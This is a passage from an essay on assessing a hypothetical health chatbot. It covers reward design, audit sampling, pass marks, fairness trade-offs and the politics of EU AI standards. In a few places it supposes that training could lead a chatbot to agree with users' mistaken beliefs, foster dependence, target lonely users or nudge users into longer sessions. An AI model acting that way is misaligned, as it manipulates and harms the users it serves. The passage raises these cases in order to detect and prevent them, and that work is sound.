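The developer has to do the check in each language, because a reward that works in language A may fail in language C if clinicians who use C have fewer reference works. The developer still needs the separate reward for clarity and respect.

Thumbs-up clicks would need more checks before the developer could use them in the reward. The assessor asks the developer to write the same medical question in three versions, where the user states a correct belief, a mistaken belief or no belief. The tone of the replies may differ, but the medical facts should not. She also wants clinicians to read the conversations that got a thumbs-up despite low accuracy, and users to say two weeks later whether the advice helped, since people often click before they know whether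 it did.

A large enough random sample of real conversations is a further safeguard. If the chatbot behaves badly in 2% of conversations, a sample of 100 has about a 13% chance of including none of them. Reducing that chance to 5% takes a sample of 149, and the readers must also recognise the bad conversations. Because training might teach the chatbot to target a particular group, the assessor asks for separate samples from people who use it very often and people who mention being alone.

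She rejects session length as a reward at any weight. The developer may record it, because a sudden rise could mean that answers have become vague or that some users are growing dependent, but must not use it to train the model or select replies. For now, she also excludes thumbs-up clicks from the reward and sends conversations with a thumbs-down to the clinicians for review.

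## Setting pass marks and deciding who sets them

The health chatbot's assessor can now measure most of what worries her. To set a pass mark, somebody has to decide which result is good enough and how sure they need to be of it.

Suppose the limit for dangerous answers to urgent questions is 2%. In a test of 600 urgent questions in language C, the chatbot gives nine dangerous answers, or 1.5%, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.7% to 2.8%. The chatbot passes if only the measured rate counts, but fails if the developer has to show that the true rate is below 2%. Requiring proof protects patients from chatbots that were lucky in the test, but it also rejects some that meet the limit. We can't use statistics to decide which mistake is worse or whether 2% is acceptable.

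People with opposed interests can often agree on a measure, but they tend to disagree about the pass mark because, unlike a measure alone, it can keep a product off the market.

### Why agreement is hard

A pass mark that suits one system can be absurd for another. In the calculations by Rolf and colleagues, more data from a group helped a lot with sorting pictures and hardly at all with predicting students' results. A general minimum of 1,000 examples per group would be too low for sorting pictures and wastefully high for predicting results. *Standardised bias?* predicts that useful guidance on bias would need a great deal of documentation, because concerns about bias vary widely with context. Pass marks are still worth having, but it is best to set them for one use at a time. The limit for lead in drinking water is useful even though it would not suit paint.

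Disagreement about fairness is harder to avoid, because some definitions of fairness conflict. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 people who ask in C are seriously ill, compared with 20 of every 1,000 who ask in A. In both languages, the chatbot sends 90% of the seriously ill and 10% of everyone else to hospital, so its error rates are equal. But 90 of the 180 people it sends in C are seriously ill (50%), compared with 18 of the 116 it sends in A (about 16%). As long as the illness rates differ, the developer can't equalise both the error rates and the share of people sent who are seriously ill, unless the chatbot never sends anyone to hospital needlessly.

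People who disagree about which of these figures to equalise can still agree that some results are unacceptable. Hardly anyone would defend a chatbot that missed 10% of seriously ill people in A and 40% in C. Whoever sets the pass mark can rule out such a chatbot and require the developer to publish both figures.

Some groups can't be identified from the data. If members of an ethnic minority speak A like most of the country, a high error rate for them won't show in the average for A. The developer could find it by recording every user's ethnicity, but that would create a list that somebody could steal or misuse. A few hundred volunteers would be enough for a test. They could tell an independent body their ethnicity, and that body could run the test and pass on only the error rates. FHIBE found willing participants for a similar purpose. Volunteers may differ from people who refuse, so the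 result would be useful but not conclusive.

Secrecy can make a pass mark impossible to enforce. Suppose the makers of the chatbot's base model tell the assessor that the mix of languages in their corpus is a trade secret. She could set a minimum share for C, but she couldn't check whether they had met it. An inspector could look at the data in confidence, as OpenAI's outside assessors do with some of its internal information, though the public would then have to trust the inspector. Alternatively, she could set a limit on errors in the model's answers in C, which any buyer can test, but testing answers can't establish whether the raters earned a living wage.

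If the pass mark is a fixed number, developers can also work out the easiest way to meet it. Suppose the rule required at least one conversation for every combination of illness and age band. Someone could write the 71 missing conversations in C in an afternoon, one line each, and the data would pass, but speakers of C would gain almost nothing. This is a strong argument against counting items in the developer's own data, but a weaker one against numerical limits in general. Padding the training data won't make a chatbot pass a test of 600 new questions, provided the developer hasn't seen them and somebody replaces them after each use.

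### Limits, procedures and reasoned cases

A numerical limit is very useful because someone who distrusts the developer can check it and should get the same answer. China's limits on unlawful content work this way. The European Commission's checklist for reviewing harmonised standards also favours this approach. It says that a standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices and that its tests should be reproducible and objectively verifiable. But a limit on faulty items works badly when the problem is that people are missing from the data, because only items in the data can be counted.

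EN 18286 mainly requires providers to follow a process, which includes planning their data, recording their decisions and checking their suppliers. These requirements suit a recruitment tool as well as a chatbot. They can also expose a mistake before anyone has collected the data, when it is easy to correct.

The invented case shows the weakness of this approach. The developer now sends the written limit on empty combinations that the assessor requested, signed by the head of product. Up to 80 of the 160 combinations in each language may be empty, and the developer's reason is that many illnesses are rare. The collection in C has 71 empty combinations, so it passes under the procedure even though it has no conversations about poisoned toddlers.

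An outside reviewer who judges the developer's reasoned case could reject the figure of 80. The developer would have to explain why poisoning in small children counts the same as a harmless rash in adults, and would probably fail. This design suits unusual uses best because the developer can fit the argument to the particular system. But the verdict depends on who reads the case. Reviewers of a long safety argument may agree with each other no more than the psychiatrists who scored chatbot replies did. The developer also knows more than the reviewer and often pays for the review, which a small company may not be able to afford.

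A regulator can use both limits and a required process. Limits make sense for dangers that can be counted, and a required process produces the records that a reviewer needs. The choice of limit and any exception to it still need to be justified with reasons.

### What survey researchers agreed on

Opinion researchers had a similar problem. They publish figures about whole populations based on samples that readers can't inspect, and they disagree about methods. The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR) addressed this by requiring disclosure rather than setting a minimum sample size or response rate. Its code requires researchers to report, among other things, who paid for a survey, the wording of the questions, the target population, and how they drew and weighted the sample. AAPOR also publishes standard formulas for response rates, so two pollsters who name the same formula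 calculate the rate the same way.

AAPOR has put some pressure on researchers to follow these rules. In 2009 it publicly criticised a researcher for refusing to disclose basic facts about how he had estimated deaths in the Iraq war. Since 2014 it has recognised organisations that commit to routine disclosure, though it does not vouch for the quality of their surveys.

The agreement probably worked because it required little. Pollsters could keep almost any method as long as they described it, and few of the details were valuable secrets. They also shared a theory of sampling, so they knew which facts a reader would need. Elections helped too, because they regularly expose bad polls and give careful pollsters a reason to show how they work.

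The standard formulas would carry over best to AI. If developers counted subgroups and calculated rater agreement in the same way, an assessor could compare their datasheets. The other conditions are mostly missing. Election results can expose a bad poll, but no comparable event shows that a chatbot has served speakers of C badly, and many companies treat their data and rewards as trade secrets. Survey researchers agreed on what readers need to judge a poll for themselves, but not on a pass mark. That information helps a journalist compare two polls, but similar information about a chatbot would not help a parent who is asking it about a sick child.

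### Standards bodies and questions of value

In the EU, a measure of representativeness is most likely to become a pass mark through harmonised standards. The European Commission explains that if a system complies with a cited standard, the burden of proof shifts to public authorities, who have to show that the system breaks the law.

Critics object that the AI Act thereby hands questions of value, such as how to assess and reduce bias, to bodies whose expertise is mainly technical. *Standardised bias?* describes a dilemma that commentators have raised: the experts arguably lack the legitimacy to answer these questions themselves, but groups with opposed interests may never agree on the answers. The standard could end up too vague to guide anyone, or too rigid for the variety of systems and values. The European Commission (2025) acknowledged that including fundamental rights in a product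 safety law "might appear as a new challenge" for standards writers.

The case for standards bodies is that they can bring together people who know the technical detail, which lawmakers can't supply for a field that changes so quickly. The European Commission adds that companies are the main users of standards and have expertise the work requires. The bodies work by consensus, and anyone in a member country can comment on a draft during the public enquiry. The Commission reviews the finished standard before citing it, and member states and the European Parliament can formally object afterwards.

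These safeguards should catch many technical mistakes, but they are weaker on questions of value. The Commission says it can't interfere with a standard's technical content as long as the standard meets the law's requirements. Many different limits could count as "sufficiently representative", so the committee would still choose among them.

### The Ombudsman's inquiry

Outsiders can learn little about how that committee, JTC 21, makes its choices. The European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman opens inquiry concerning the development of EU standards for artificial intelligence* announced an investigation into this in September 2025. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, had complained that the standards bodies don't have to disclose who works on the standards and don't publish minutes of their meetings. It also argued that a few large companies dominate the work,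 and it wanted the Commission to introduce rules like those for its own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest.

In February 2026, the European Commission replied that it does not know whom the experts work for. The committee's online platform shows only which national standards body appointed each person. The Commission rejected the conflict-of-interest rules because they would exclude companies that provide AI systems, and with them much of the technical knowledge. It also argued that drafts and minutes are not part of EU law, and that publishing them would harm the standards bodies' commercial interests.

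The Commission answered the charge that industry dominates by citing a survey by the committee's task group on inclusiveness, which found that more than half of the experts were independent or represented civil society, public authorities or academia. This is some evidence of balance, but a count of experts doesn't show who writes the text, and the results are on a platform that requires a login. The "independent" experts could also include consultants with corporate clients, which the complainant wanted them to disclose.

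The Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, wrote in April 2026 that the reply had clarified how the Commission monitors the work but that important questions about transparency remained, according to the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*. The EU's Court of Justice had ruled in 2024 that the public interest requires access to finished harmonised standards, but it had not decided whether the same applies to minutes and lists of participants. On 27 November, Anjinho asked the Commission to improve transparency, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), but she cannot force it to comply.

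Transparency matters particularly for a pass mark. Someone who asks why a standard allows a certain error rate for a minority needs to know who argued for that rate and what they stood to gain, whereas an engineer can test whether a formula in a standard works without knowing who proposed it.

### Faster drafting and who takes part

In October 2025, CEN-CENELEC decided to have a small group finish the most delayed drafts and to shorten the steps that follow. Each draft would go to the working group for final comments and then to public enquiry. If the enquiry result was positive, the national members would skip the formal vote, and the committee would deal with any comments in the next version of the standard.

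*Speed vs Safety* (2025), by the law firm CMS, reports that several members of the technical committee warned that CEN-CENELEC's measure could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences. The measure applied to drafts on trustworthiness, datasets and bias, where consensus was proving especially difficult. CEN-CENELEC replied that the measure was exceptional and temporary, and that the enquiry remained open to everyone.

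Delay also harms people, because without a standard each provider decides alone what counts as representative. A correction to a definition can probably wait for the next version, but leaving a disputed limit until then is riskier. If a patients' organisation objected during the enquiry that a permitted error rate was too high, the standard could still be published unchanged, and companies could sell systems under it until the next version appeared.

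The dispute over how quickly to set standards now extends beyond AI. The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026) reports that in October the Commission proposed cutting the average time for a standard from six years to four. The proposal would also clarify when the Commission can fall back on "common specifications". These would leave the hard choices to the Commission, which answers to the European Parliament. As of February, though, the Commission had no plans to write any for the AI Act.

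ETUC, the trade union confederation that leads the task group on inclusiveness, says the committee is broadly attended but has too few experts for some of its work. About 200 people from 22 European countries registered for the committee's November 2025 meeting in Copenhagen. Consumers, trade unions, small companies, and groups working on equality and children's rights were represented. Commission officials said at the meeting that a shortage of technical expertise had caused much of the delay, and ETUC's newsletter noted that the dataset draft needed more contributions.

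A patients' organisation with one knowledgeable expert might therefore have real influence on that draft, if it could pay for the expert's time. The European Commission gives the trade union confederation ETUC an average of €366,000 a year for standards work of all kinds, and the consumer organisation ANEC €1.37 million. The Commission accepts that long procedures and the cost of taking part still make it hard for such organisations to contribute.

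In any case, they could influence only the subjects on the committee's list. The European Commission requested standards in ten areas, none of which is the design of feedback or rewards. ETUC's December 2025 newsletter covers both JTC 21 and its international counterpart, ISO/IEC's SC 42, and it lists no project on that subject either. The closest is ISO/IEC 25029, a draft on AI-enhanced "nudging", which could apply to a chatbot that steers users into longer sessions. Its stated scope covers the nudging but not the training objective that led the chatbot to do it.

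### A provisional pass mark for the health chatbot

Without an official pass mark for either the data or the feedback, the assessor writes her own.

| Condition | Reason |
|---|---|
| In each language, every urgent combination of illness and age has at least 20 conversations that a speaker has checked | A gap on poisoning is more dangerous than a gap on mild rashes |
| On 600 new urgent questions in each language, at most five answers are dangerous | Five is the most that still shows a true rate below 2% |
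| Everyone who compares answers in a language can read it | Translation can hide mistakes in meaning and tone |
| Raters earn at least the local living wage for all their hours, including training, and can skip disturbing items at full pay | Accurate feedback doesn't excuse mistreating the people who give it |
| Session length and thumbs-up clicks have no weight in the reward | Both can reward answers that harm the user |

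Health professionals decide which combinations are urgent. The limit of 2% comes from an audit of the country's telephone nurse service, where 2% of urgent calls ended in dangerous advice. The assessor reasons that the chatbot shouldn't be worse than the help people already have. The figure of 20 conversations is less well supported. It leaves room for several poisons and several ways of describing them, but she would change it if a training experiment showed that more were needed or fewer were enough.

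The test is strict. A chatbot with a true rate of 1% would give six dangerous answers on average, so it would fail more than half the time. The developer can reduce the risk of failing this way by paying for a longer test. With 1,800 questions, the limit becomes 24 dangerous answers, and the same chatbot would pass more than nine times in ten.

The present chatbot fails because it gave nine dangerous answers in C, none of the raters reads C, and the collection has no conversations in C about poisoning in children under five. The developer can make a written case for an exception to the rule on conversations, for example if the chatbot immediately gives the emergency number whenever someone mentions poison. There are no exceptions to the limit on dangerous answers.

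The assessor only makes a recommendation. The head of patient safety at the national health authority can reject the chatbot and stop its launch. This official answers to parliament and takes no money from the developer. The official has to hear from patients and carers who speak each language before deciding, and has to publish the reasons for any decision that goes against their advice. The official can also reject the pass mark, because a chatbot may answer a hundred times as many urgent questions as the nurses do, and at that scale even 2% could mean more dangerous advice than the country is willing to accept.
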